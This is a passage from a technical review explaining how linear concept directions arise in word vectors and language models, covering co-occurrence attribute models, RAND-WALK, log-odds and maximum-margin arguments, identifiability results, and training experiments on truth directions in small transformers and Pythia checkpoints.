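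In a realistic vocabulary no such cut-off exists. The strength of a product pattern is proportional to the product of the signal strengths involved, so the product of two strong attributes (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) comes before a weak attribute (0.3). Any number of coordinates that includes the weak attribute therefore also includes some products. ln M has no product patterns. With d attributes it has at most d + 1 patterns, each a mixture of the attributes plus a constant vector, even when one value of an attribute is much rarer than the other. Every word vector is then an offset plus one contribution per attribute, which is exact additive composition. When Korchinski and colleagues simulated eight attributes with randomly drawn strengths, the vectors from ln M solved every analogy once they had eight coordinates.

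Much of this result follows from assuming that the attributes are independent. Their effects on word probabilities then multiply, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which produce parallelograms. How much the model explains depends on how close real text comes to independence and how far it can depart from independence before the parallelograms disappear.

### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

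Korchinski and colleagues damaged their artificial vocabulary in three ways. In the first test, they multiplied every co-occurrence probability by a random factor exp(ξ), where ξ has mean zero and standard deviation σ. This adds ξ to each entry of ln M. The analogies still worked very well with σ around 1, when a typical probability is too high or too low by a factor of nearly three.

An attribute's pattern stands out from the noise because the attribute shifts all the entries of ln M in a coordinated way, while the errors are unrelated and mostly cancel. With eight attributes there are 2⁸ = 256 words. The strength of an attribute's pattern in ln M is 256·γ, or about 141 if s is 0.5. The strongest pattern in pure noise has a strength of about 2σ·√256, which is 32 for σ = 1. Adding words widens the gap, since the strength of the attribute's pattern grows with the size of the vocabulary and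 that of the noise only with its square root.

Noise harms vectors that have too many coordinates. Once the vectors capture the attributes, each further coordinate adds only noise, and the analogies break down when the number of coordinates, K, reaches roughly the square root of the vocabulary size divided by σ. For 256 words and σ = 1, this is on the order of 16 coordinates.

The second test dropped the unrealistic assumption that every combination of attributes has a word. Twelve attributes give 4,096 possible words, and Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15 per cent of them, or about 600, which removed more than 97 per cent of the entries in the table. They also added noise with σ = 0.1. The analogies still held very well for vectors with twelve or more coordinates, as the theory predicts when the remaining words far outnumber the attributes.

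The third test addressed a puzzling result from 2020. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from a corpus all direct co-occurrences of the pairs behind an analogy, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and the analogy survived. In the eight-attribute vocabulary, the pairs that differ only in a given attribute account for 256 of 65,536 entries, or 0.4 per cent. Setting them to zero in ln M hardly changes the attribute's pattern, because the co-occurrences of "king" and "queen" with all the other words still reflect their gender. Accuracy was again perfect at eight coordinates, whether the altered entries belonged to the strongest attribute or the weakest. A gender direction therefore does not depend on sentences that mention a king and a queen together.

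The group then tested the model on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the 19,544 analogy questions that Mikolov's group had compiled. Vectors from ln M did better than vectors from M, but their accuracy levelled off as coordinates were added, whereas the model predicts that it would reach 100 per cent. Different kinds of analogy became solvable at different numbers of coordinates, as expected if their attributes differ in strength. Removing the direct pairs reduced accuracy only slightly until the number of coordinates became large. These results fit the model, but none of them directly measures whether attributes act independently in Wikipedia.

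One practical detail of the comparison matters a good deal. Many pairs of words never occur together, so M is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to M before taking the logarithm. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, show how badly the plain logarithm can do. They built vectors with 200 coordinates from 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The closest fit to ln M solved only 8.4 per cent of the analogies, because it spent most of its accuracy on pairs that hardly ever occur together. Replacing negative entries with zero raised the figure to 50.6 per cent. A substitute with a lower limit did better still, at 66.3 per cent:

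M* = 2(M − 1)/(M + 1)

M* is close to ln M when M is near 1, but never falls below −2. In the example with two attributes, M* takes the values 0.77, −0.29 and −1.20, while ln M takes the values 0.81, −0.29 and −1.39. The values of M* are not quite evenly spaced, so M* contains a faint product pattern, 7 per cent as strong as an attribute, compared with 50 per cent in M.

The usual methods for training word vectors don't compute M*. Word2vec, the method from Mikolov's group, uses gradient descent to minimize a loss that falls as dot products grow for words that occur together and shrink for words drawn at random. It solved 68.0 per cent of the analogies in the same test. A direct calculation from M* comes close to this score, which suggests that gradient descent finds nearly the same patterns.

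### Strong attributes come first

Gradient descent learns these patterns at different times. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) exactly solves a simple case, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The network receives an item, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and has to predict its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim. The table of items and properties splits into patterns in much the same way as M. The strongest pattern that distinguishes the items separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers.

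If the weights start out very small, the network picks up each pattern separately. The correction to each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other layer, so a pattern grows in proportion to what the network already has of it. It starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The time until the pattern is nearly complete is

t = (τ/s)·ln(s/ε)

where s is now the strength of the pattern, ε its starting size and τ a unit of time set by the step size. With ε = 0.001, patterns of strength 4, 2 and 1 take 2.1, 3.8 and 6.9 units. A network with a single layer takes τ·ln(s/ε), or 8.3, 7.6 and 6.9 units, and so learns all three at about the same time. The strict order comes from having more than one layer.

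During training, the two-layer network temporarily predicts that salmon can fly, because it learns to distinguish animals from plants before it learns to distinguish fish from birds. The error disappears once it learns the second distinction.

Karkada and colleagues obtained nearly the same result for word vectors. They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation, chose word-pair weights that kept the mathematics tractable, and showed that training then amounts to fitting M* with dot products. Starting from very small vectors, gradient descent learns the patterns of M* one at a time, strongest first. One step of the derivation still lacks a rigorous proof, but the predicted curves closely matched their training runs. The simplified method solved 65.1 per cent of the analogies. In the two-attribute example, with a starting size of 0.001, the product pattern would take about nine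 times as long to appear as the attributes. Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as using fewer coordinates, and both leave the parallelogram less distorted.

The patterns found in Wikipedia look less tidy than those of the attribute model. The three strongest correspond to topics: people's names, government and geography. By the hundredth, the words at the extremes have no obvious connection. No single pattern corresponds to "past tense" or "feminine". The displacement for a relation combines a handful of the stronger patterns. For pairs like "went" and "going", many of these concern history or change over time. The attribute directions in real word vectors are thus combinations of the components that training adds.

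### How noise limits the recovery of a direction

A displacement draws on only a few patterns, so the others contribute mostly noise. Karkada and colleagues measured this noise using about 30 word pairs for each relation. A single component would account for all the displacements if they were identical, while no component would stand out if they were unrelated. The displacements between their word vectors looked like random vectors that shared one strong component, the average displacement. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the strength of this component divided by the average strength of all components.

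As training added patterns, the ratio first rose, because the early patterns contained most of the relation, and then fell, because later ones added more noise than signal. Relations with a higher peak ratio had better analogy scores, but the scores did not always drop when the ratio did. With more coordinates, the words also lie further apart, so "Tokyo" can remain the nearest word to Japan + Paris − France even though the sum misses it by a wider margin. Analogy accuracy can therefore stay the same while the direction becomes less precise.

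There is also a point at which noise prevents a category from being learned at all. Saxe and colleagues worked it out for a category hidden in a large table of items and properties. Suppose that a group of Kₒ items shares K_f typical properties. A member has each of these with probability p, and all other combinations of item and property occur with probability q. With Nₒ items and N_f properties in total, the result depends on a single number, the coherence of the category:

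C = [(p − q)²/(q(1 − q))]·KₒK_f/√(NₒN_f)

If the coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category, however long it trains. Above 1, the network learns the category more accurately as C increases. When p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the factor in square brackets is 1. With these values, among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items with 40 typical properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 35 of each, the coherence is 0.97 and the network does not learn the category. The formula assumes that categories do not overlap and that the network has no nonlinear steps, so the exact threshold will not apply to a language model.

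### The random-walk account

An earlier theory derives the dot-product rule without using attributes. *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) models a text as words generated from a topic vector c that drifts slowly through a space. The probability that the next word is w is proportional to exp(c·v(w)), where v(w) is the word's vector, as in the softmax at the end of a language model. Neighbouring words come from almost the same c, so two words occur together often if their vectors point in similar directions.

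The calculation depends on one assumption, that the word vectors are spread evenly over all directions. The denominator of the softmax is then nearly the same number Z for every topic, and averaging over all topics gives

ln P(w) ≈ |v(w)|²/2d − ln Z

ln P(w,w′) ≈ |v(w) + v(w′)|²/2d − 2 ln Z

where d is now the number of coordinates. Subtracting ln P(w) and ln P(w′) from the second line leaves

ln M(w,w′) ≈ v(w)·v(w′)/d

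This explains why a few hundred coordinates can reproduce a table with billions of entries, but only roughly. On Wikipedia the average error was 17 per cent, which is large compared with the gap between the best and the second-best answer to a typical analogy. Arora and colleagues thought that earlier explanations had overlooked this problem. (They also objected that GloVe's derivation assumed linear relations from the start.)

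They explain that the errors average out. Each word in the vocabulary gives one equation, which specifies that word's dot product with the displacement between "man" and "woman". Their vocabulary has 68,430 words, so there are 68,430 equations for perhaps 300 unknowns. The solution that best fits all of them is much more accurate than any single equation. They prove that combining the equations multiplies the relative error by √(d/n), where d is the number of unknowns and n is the number of words, or about one fifteenth in this case. The attribute model withstands noise for essentially the same reason.

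Korchinski and colleagues reject the assumption of even spread because it would make all the patterns in ln M equally strong. In Wikipedia, the strengths vary widely, and the strongest patterns have meanings related to the analogies. Arora and colleagues had already found that, for 1,000 random topics, the denominator mostly stayed within 10 per cent of its average. They also found that the spread of the word vectors in their least-used direction was about a third of the typical spread. Their theorem about averaging needs only this weaker kind of evenness, so the objection applies more to the idealised model than to the theorem.

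A more serious gap is that nothing in the random walk would make "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as "man" and "woman", so Arora and colleagues have to assume that the ratios agree, up to noise. The attribute model derives this agreement from independence, so it better explains where the directions come from.

### From word vectors to language models

Analogies remain the main evidence for all these theories, and the scores depend heavily on the test. Pennington and colleagues reported that GloVe, with 300 coordinates and 42 billion tokens of text, answered 75.0 per cent of the 19,544 questions correctly. Lee and colleagues reported that its accuracy was below 30 per cent on BATS, a larger set of analogies from *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016). The attribute model could explain these low scores,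 since some relations may have a weak signal or affect the co-occurrences of different words in different ways. But this explanation is after the fact, and would be more convincing if someone first measured the strength of each relation's signal and then predicted the scores from it.

A static vector also has to represent every meaning of a word. "Bank", for example, appears near words about money and words about rivers. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores such words, as well as attributes that form a hierarchy. A transformer computes a new activation for each occurrence of a word, so it can represent the two meanings differently.

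There is some evidence that co-occurrence still matters in transformers. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merullo and others, which examined two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The study found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, directly compared predictions from co-occurrence with language model activations. They extended the theory to attributes that vary by degrees, such as dates and places, by assuming that how often two such words occur together depends only on how far apart the dates or places are. The theory then predicts that the words lie along curves, and the predicted shapes for months and years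 closely matched those in both word vectors and language models.

A linear readout can recover the year even when the vectors for the years lie on a curve. Each coordinate of a year's vector rises and falls like a wave along the timeline, and a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a steadily rising line. The readout's squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of coordinates it uses.

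The 2026 paper also repeats the removal test with months. After the group deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table, the months were still in the right order in word vectors with 1,000 coordinates. Co-occurrences with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to recover the order. As with gender, the arrangement of a few words depends on the rest of the vocabulary.

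When a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the arrangement of the months in a language model becomes more regular from layer to layer. The theory cannot explain this because it relies only on how often pairs of words occur together, and Karkada and colleagues leave it as an open problem. Other theories start from the task of predicting the next token from its whole context. One example, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), also traces concepts to the strongest patterns in the statistics of the training text.

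## How next-token prediction and gradient descent produce concept directions

Theories of concept directions in transformers start either from the task of predicting the next token or from the way the model is built.

### Matching log-odds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes text in terms of hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word concerns royalty but leaves its gender open. The next token settles every concept, since each combination of values corresponds to exactly one token. The context influences the next token only through the concepts it settles.

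Suppose that gender is independent of the other concepts, and that feminine words are a third as common as masculine ones. In a context that leaves gender open, "queen" should then be a third as likely as "king", and "woman" a third as likely as "man". If the model has learned these ratios, the softmax formula gives

h·(u(queen) − u(king)) = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10

h·(u(woman) − u(man)) = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10

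Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

h·[(u(queen) − u(king)) − (u(woman) − u(man))] = 0

The vector in square brackets is perpendicular to the activation of every context that does not determine gender. If these activations span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the two displacements are identical. If they span only part of the space, the displacements have the same component in that part. The reasoning is the same as for GloVe's ratios, with contexts in place of neighbouring words.

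The theorem excludes contexts that settle gender, such as "She is the", because they make one word of each pair impossible and the logarithm of zero is not finite. These are the contexts in which distinguishing the genders matters most for a model's predictions. If feminine and masculine words were equally common, the log-odds would be ln 1 = 0, and the theorem would show only that the displacements have no component in the part of the space that it covers.

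The ratio also has to hold for words that the context rules out. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", both "man" and "woman" have zero probability in this description of text, so the training data do not determine the ratio between them.

Real concepts are rarely independent. For example, if rulers are more likely than other people to be men, the log-odds of gender depend on royalty. Jiang and colleagues prove that the displacements for a concept then lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions (again leaving out part of the space), where n is the number of other concepts directly linked to it. The displacements may therefore span up to two dimensions with one link and up to 32 with five.

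### The drift towards the widest margin

The second half of the paper deals with the contexts that settle a concept. Take one context that makes the next word feminine, with activation h(F), and one that makes it masculine, with activation h(M), and suppose that both leave everything else open. Let r stand for u(queen) − u(king). "King" is impossible in the first context, so training pushes h(F)·r up without limit. In the second context it pushes h(M)·r down. Jiang and colleagues represent this part of training by the loss

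exp(−h(F)·r) + exp(h(M)·r)

This is a classification problem in which the two contexts are the data points and r is the weight vector. If the two activations stay fixed, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies, so r grows without bound and its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. The difference u(woman) − u(man) is trained on the same two contexts with the same loss, so it approaches the same direction, regardless of how frequent the words are.

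The exponential explains why the direction settles at all. Each step adds to r a sum of data points, and each point's weight is the exponential of minus its current score. As the scores grow, the points closest to the boundary dominate this sum, so r turns into a combination of those points. Soudry and colleagues show that, after t steps, the weights are

r(t) = r̂·ln t + remainder

where r̂ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets.

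A small example can be solved exactly. Let h(F) = (2, 0) and h(M) = (0, −1). The loss is exp(−2r₁) + exp(−r₂), and for very small steps gradient descent gives

r₁ = ½ ln(4t + exp(2·starting value of r₁))

r₂ = ln(t + exp(starting value of r₂))

where t now means the number of steps times the step size. The table starts the two displacements at right angles to each other.

| t | queen − king | woman − man | Angle between the two | Angle from queen − king to the maximum-margin direction |
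|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | 63° |
| 1 | (1.22, 0.69) | (0.80, 1.31) | 29° | 34° |
| 10 | (1.93, 2.40) | (1.86, 2.54) | 3° | 12° |
| 1,000 | (4.15, 6.91) | (4.15, 6.91) | 0° | 4° |
| 1,000,000 | (7.60, 13.82) | (7.60, 13.82) | 0° | 2° |

The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), which puts both contexts 0.89 from the boundary. At t = 10, the displacements are still far from this direction but already almost parallel to each other, so they don't have to finish drifting toward it to become parallel. After t = 10, they mostly grow longer while turning very slowly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes for the general case.

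The example has only two coordinates, which makes the alignment look faster than it would be in a language model. Every step adds a multiple of a context's activation to r, so training on these two contexts cannot change the part of r that is perpendicular to both. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, most of a random starting vector is perpendicular to them. If each displacement in the example also had a perpendicular component of length 1, unrelated to the other's, the cosine between the displacements would be about 0.91 at t = 10 and 0.985 at t = 1,000. These components never shrink, and the rest of each displacement grows only logarithmically. Larger steps can speed up the alignment. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a proof that with aggressive step sizes the error in the direction shrinks as 1/t.

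In the example, the readout also ends up 37 degrees away from the displacement between contexts, because the readout approaches (1, 2) while the displacement, h(F) − h(M), is (2, 1). The example fixes the contexts' activations, but real training changes them too. Jiang and colleagues consider two vectors p and q that gradient descent trains together with the loss exp(−p·q). Each step adds a small multiple of q to p and the same multiple of p to q. This multiplies p + q by a number slightly above 1 and p − q by a number slightly below 1, so p and q become parallel.

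They extend this to the full problem and prove that the displacements of all the word pairs and the displacement between the contexts approach one shared direction. This may help explain why the ordinary dot product often works well enough, even though Park and colleagues showed that the training loss does not determine which inner product to use.

### What the drift assumes

These proofs simplify training considerably.

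| Assumption | In a real language model |
|---|---|
| Each combination of concepts has exactly one token | Many combinations have no token, and many tokens have several meanings |
| Each context and each token has its own freely adjustable vector | Layers compute the activations with weights that all contexts share |
| The two contexts settle one concept and leave the rest open | Most contexts settle many concepts at once |
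| The wrong word has a probability of exactly zero | Its probability is usually small but positive |
| The loss is exponential and treats each word pair separately | The softmax loss compares all tokens at once |
| Plain gradient descent takes suitably small steps forever | Developers use other methods, such as Adam, and stop |
| For joint training, the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long | Roughly true of random vectors in many dimensions |

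The most important assumption is that some probabilities are exactly zero. If "king" instead follows the feminine context once for every 999 times that "queen" does, the log-odds have a finite target, ln 999 ≈ 6.9, and the drift stops when r reaches it. In the example, r₁ ends at half the target for the feminine context, and r₂ ends at the absolute value of the target for the masculine context. The displacements of two word pairs are therefore parallel only if the ratio of the feminine target to the masculine target is the same for both pairs. Without exact zeros, the argument relies on a looser form of log-odds matching.

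When training contexts determine the values of several concepts at once, the direction for one concept can come to depend on the value of another. In a simulation with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained only on contexts that determined both of the first two. The displacement for the second concept then changed with the value of the first, as if "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" pointed in different directions. Training on a more varied set of contexts removed this dependence.

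Their larger simulations gave more favourable results. They generated random networks of three to seven dependent concepts and trained output and context vectors on every possible context. The displacements for a concept had average cosines of at least 0.97, both among word pairs and between word pairs and contexts. Log-odds matching did not hold in these data, so it does not explain why the vectors aligned. The results were similar when they used Adam instead of gradient descent and when they left out some contexts.

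The context vectors in the simulations could be adjusted freely, so a test on a real model was still needed. The researchers took matching French and Spanish passages from books, averaged the differences between their context vectors in Llama-2-7b, and compared the result with the output directions for 27 concepts. The average difference had a higher cosine similarity with the direction for the matching language concept than with those for unrelated concepts, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations.

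### What accurate prediction determines

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) studies what a model's activations must look like if its next-token probabilities are exactly right, without considering gradient descent. Its results are identifiability results, which establish how far the data determine the hidden quantities. The concepts in this analysis can have more than two values and can depend on each other in any way, and different combinations of concepts can produce the same text.

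They assume that the context x and the next token y are related only through the concepts. For any combination of concept values c, Bayes' rule then gives

ln P(y|x) = ln P(c|x) + ln P(y|c) − ln P(c|x,y)

For a model that predicts perfectly, the left side equals h·u(y) minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The next step is to average the equation over all combinations, weighting each by P(c|y), and to subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. The denominator cancels:

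h·(u(y) − u(y₀)) = sum over c of [P(c|y) − P(c|y₀)]·ln P(c|x) + constant − remainder

The constant does not depend on the context. The remainder collects the terms with P(c|x,y) and P(c|x,y₀). Each token gives one such equation, and with as many independent equations as the activation has coordinates, one can solve for h. If the remainder is negligible,

h ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) is the list of ln P(c|x) for every combination c, A is a fixed matrix and b is an offset.

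Concept directions follow from this formula. Take two contexts that differ in a single yes-or-no concept and leave little doubt about any concept. The other terms cancel, and the activations differ by

h(x₁) − h(x₀) ≈ a·(change in the concept's log-odds)

with one vector a for all such pairs. The length of the displacement depends on how certain the contexts are. Going from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance of "feminine" changes the log-odds by 4.4, and going from 1 to 99 per cent changes them by 9.2, so the second displacement is about twice as long.

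The proof needs several conditions besides perfect prediction:

- There are enough tokens with independent output vectors. A model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,097 tokens whose differences from the reference token are linearly independent. Randomly initialised training almost always achieves this.
- The context and the next token together nearly determine all the concepts.
- Each of the chosen tokens reveals nearly the same about the concepts as the reference token does. The closer the previous condition comes to holding exactly, the smaller the permitted difference.
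- For a given context, replacing one chosen token with the reference token barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

Liu and colleagues call these conditions mild, arguing that only a few concepts are involved in producing any given token. The third condition is hard to accept because it rules out choosing both "king" and "queen", which indicate opposite genders. It also makes the differences P(c|y) − P(c|y₀) small, and the matrix A is built from these differences. The conditions that remove the remainder therefore also weaken the term meant to explain concept directions.

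The theorem is further limited because it holds only up to a linear map, A. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, and A compresses their log-probabilities into 4,096 coordinates, so in general they can't all be recovered. Since A is unknown, the theorem also implies nothing about the angles between concept directions. In the classification of *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, the theorem supports parallel displacements and readouts with adjustable thresholds but not perpendicular directions.

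Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theorem on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families. For the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, they computed displacements and fitted linear probes, then took the dot product of each displacement with each probe's weights. The products were large when the displacement and probe belonged to the same concept and small otherwise. But they fitted the probes to the same word pairs they used to compute the displacements, so much of this agreement would be expected even if the theorem does not apply.

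### Theorems about the last layer, evidence from the middle

Both derivations start from the score h·u(y), so, like the theorems of Park and colleagues, they cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues object to using such results to justify claims about earlier layers.

Experiments support this objection. According to their survey, probes and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. Probes for places and dates stop gaining accuracy about halfway through the network. A study of six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, found the 15th of 28 layers most effective. Nonlinear shapes turned up most often in the last layer, where the theorems would predict straight directions.

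Part of the mismatch may arise because the theorems concern attributes of the next token, while sentiment and truth are attributes of the text so far. In "The film was dreadful. We saw it last", the next word is probably "week" or "night", and the reviewer's opinion hardly affects the choice. The last layer therefore has little need to represent sentiment at that point, even though later words may depend on it. If this explanation is right, attributes of the next word should be clearest at the end of the model. It would still not explain why sentiment has a direction in the middle layers.

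### Components that read through linear maps

An account based on the architecture could fill this gap, because it applies to every layer. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that some parts of a transformer receive information only through fixed linear maps. When attention copies information from an earlier token, it multiplies that token's activation by the same matrix in every context. The final scoring step also uses a fixed matrix.

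Suppose that a later component obtains a concept through such a map, by means of a readout w. The value of w·h must then be the same in any two contexts where the concept has the same value:

w·h(context 1) = w·h(context 2), so w·(h(context 1) − h(context 2)) = 0

The two activations can differ by any amount perpendicular to w, but not along it. The phrase "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and the word "France" must therefore represent the concept of France in the same way for the component to recognise it in both. This still holds after the rescaling between layers, which subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their spread and multiplies each by a fixed number. These steps turn a fixed direction into another fixed direction and change only the strength of the signal.

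A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates cannot give every token a direction perpendicular to all the others. Saurez and colleagues argue that the most efficient solution is to build the output vectors from shared directions, such as a mammal direction for both "dog" and "cat".

The first premise is the weak point, because the theorem applies to "communicable" concepts, which are defined as those a linear readout can recover in every context. The theorem therefore derives the consequences of having a linear readout, but doesn't show that any particular concept must have one. Those consequences are also modest, since a linear readout does not imply a constant displacement. The proof assumes that an activation divides uniquely into a relevant part and a remainder, which is true only if the relevant part is defined to lie along w.

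A second premise is that the model extracts concepts from its activations using linear maps. The feed-forward network starts with weighted sums, but it then applies a nonlinear function and combines the results, so it can detect a concept that no single linear readout can recover. Attention multiplies two activations together to select which earlier tokens to copy from, and Saurez and colleagues accept that their result may not hold there.

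A model can learn a task without making its answers readable by a linear probe. In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours) and replaced the final linear scoring step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe also succeeded.

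They take this as evidence that linear readers require linear structure, while nonlinear readers only allow it. The claim about nonlinear readers is well supported, but it counts against the theory for the middle layers, where the activations go into feed-forward networks, which are nonlinear readers of this kind.

Saurez and colleagues also tested whether a concept has one direction in all contexts. If it does, the activation for the word "France" should supply that direction, and activations for descriptions of France that never name it should line up with it. They used such word directions, without any training, to classify descriptions from the outputs of single attention components. The best component in Llama-3-8B was right for 84 per cent of the animals and 52 per cent of the emotional sentences, with six classes in each task.

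In GPT-2 Small, which is older and much smaller than Llama, the best component classified only 17 per cent of the emotional sentences correctly, no better than guessing. But choosing the class name that the same model gave the highest probability as an answer was correct half the time. GPT-2 has the same kinds of linear maps as Llama, so the architecture alone does not guarantee that a word gives a usable direction for its concept.

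A narrower version of the account still looks promising. Concepts that attention copies from one token to another have to pass through a linear map in the middle of the network, so they should have clearer directions than concepts that only feed-forward networks use, which don't have to pass through one. The analogy tests of Feucht, Wallace and Bau fit this prediction. The arithmetic worked much better after they passed activations through the weights of the attention components that copy word meanings.

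Such tests would have to identify what attention copies without relying on a linear probe, or they would again be circular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also leaves open the possibility that a layer stores concepts in a nonlinear arrangement but later layers can still read them linearly, and the tests would have to allow for this. The architecture does not explain why linear structure fades towards the last layer, since the final scoring step is as linear as attention's copying.

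## Training experiments that show directions forming

Several groups have watched directions form, either by training small networks on data they designed or by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at different stages of its training. These experiments can address concepts that the theories handle poorly, such as truth.

### A direction for truth in a one-layer transformer

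*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a sentence that calls the moon landing a hoax, so detecting falsehood helps a model predict the text.

The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Among events whose status was certain, 2.1 per cent were marked as not having happened. Pairs of events in the same article both had this label 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But a correct report that a meeting did not take place would get the same label, so the figures show that denials cluster but don't establish that falsehoods do.

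Their artificial text consists of four-token sequences such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome", in which two subjects are each followed by an answer (the paper calls answers "attributes"). Each subject has one correct answer. With probability ρ, both answers in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from the list of answers.

A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. A model that checks the first pair can be nearly certain in true sequences and spread its prediction over all the answers in random ones. With a long list of answers, this lowers the average loss on the second answer by

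−ρ·ln ρ − (1 − ρ)·ln(1 − ρ)

The gain is 0.69 at ρ = 0.5, 0.056 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.008 at ρ = 0.999. It is zero at ρ = 1, where every sequence is true and representing truth doesn't help the model.

The group trained a transformer with one attention layer, a normalisation step and no feed-forward network on 512 subjects and 512 answers, with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, it had memorised the correct answers and predicted them with near certainty, even in random sequences. Linear probes could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, when they abruptly began to succeed. At about the same time, the model's confidence in the memorised answer fell when the first pair was wrong. A higher ρ delayed this second phase, as expected if the improvement in loss drives it. The separation still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not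 at ρ = 1.

### How normalisation creates the separation

To find the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues simplified the model further. They gave every token its own coordinate, made attention average all the tokens so far, and trained only one matrix, which determines what each token contributes to that average. After training, each subject adds its correct answer and subtracts itself, while each answer adds its subject and subtracts itself. If all these contributions have size 1, then

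"France" contributes Paris − France

"Paris" contributes France − Paris

"Rome" contributes Italy − Rome

"France" and "Paris" cancel completely. "France" and "Rome" leave Paris − France + Italy − Rome, a vector of length 2.

In the simplest case, the activation at the first answer is half of this sum plus two vectors of length 1, one for the token and one for its position. These three vectors are perpendicular to each other because words have separate input and output coordinates. The activation therefore has a length of √2 ≈ 1.41 for a true pair and √3 ≈ 1.73 for a false one. Normalisation divides the activation by its length, which reduces the position coordinate from 1 to 0.71 for the true pair and to 0.58 for the false one, so a threshold of 0.64 on this coordinate separates them.

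Without normalisation, no readout and threshold can separate true pairs from false ones. Each token contributes the same vector whatever the other token is, so the activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Any readout therefore has the same average over the two true pairs as over the two false ones. In the fully trained model, probes also succeeded only after normalisation. Normalisation also makes the signal useful, because dividing by a smaller length gives larger scores and so a more confident prediction of the second answer.

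The group also proved that, in a version without position vectors, three steps of gradient descent are enough to produce this pattern of contributions, up to small errors. The proof holds even at ρ = 1, where truth has no predictive value, so in the simplified model the direction is a by-product of memorising facts. The fully trained model, however, formed no direction at ρ = 1, possibly because training on true sequences alone pushes attention towards the current token and keeps the first pair from influencing the prediction. If so, the random sequences matter because they make attention to the first pair useful for prediction.

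### What carries over to larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with small transformers that had feed-forward networks, using English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts and altered versions of them. They paired sentences so that both were true or both false, again with ρ = 0.99, and saw the same two phases. But they trained on one relation at a time, such as where people work, so the result does not explain why a single direction would separate true from false statements on many subjects.

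In Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding three times the vector from the average false activation to the average true activation at layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences. This supports the idea that the model uses earlier falsehoods to predict later ones.

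The group then examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, using facts that followed either true or false statements. The probe score in the table is the probability that a probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones, measured as a difference in entropy.

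| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

In Pythia, memorisation and the truth direction grew together, with no abrupt second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. They also found that the separation builds up gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalisation creates it. Large models may therefore encode truth for the same reason as small ones, but probably through a different mechanism.

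### Relations that become linear with frequency

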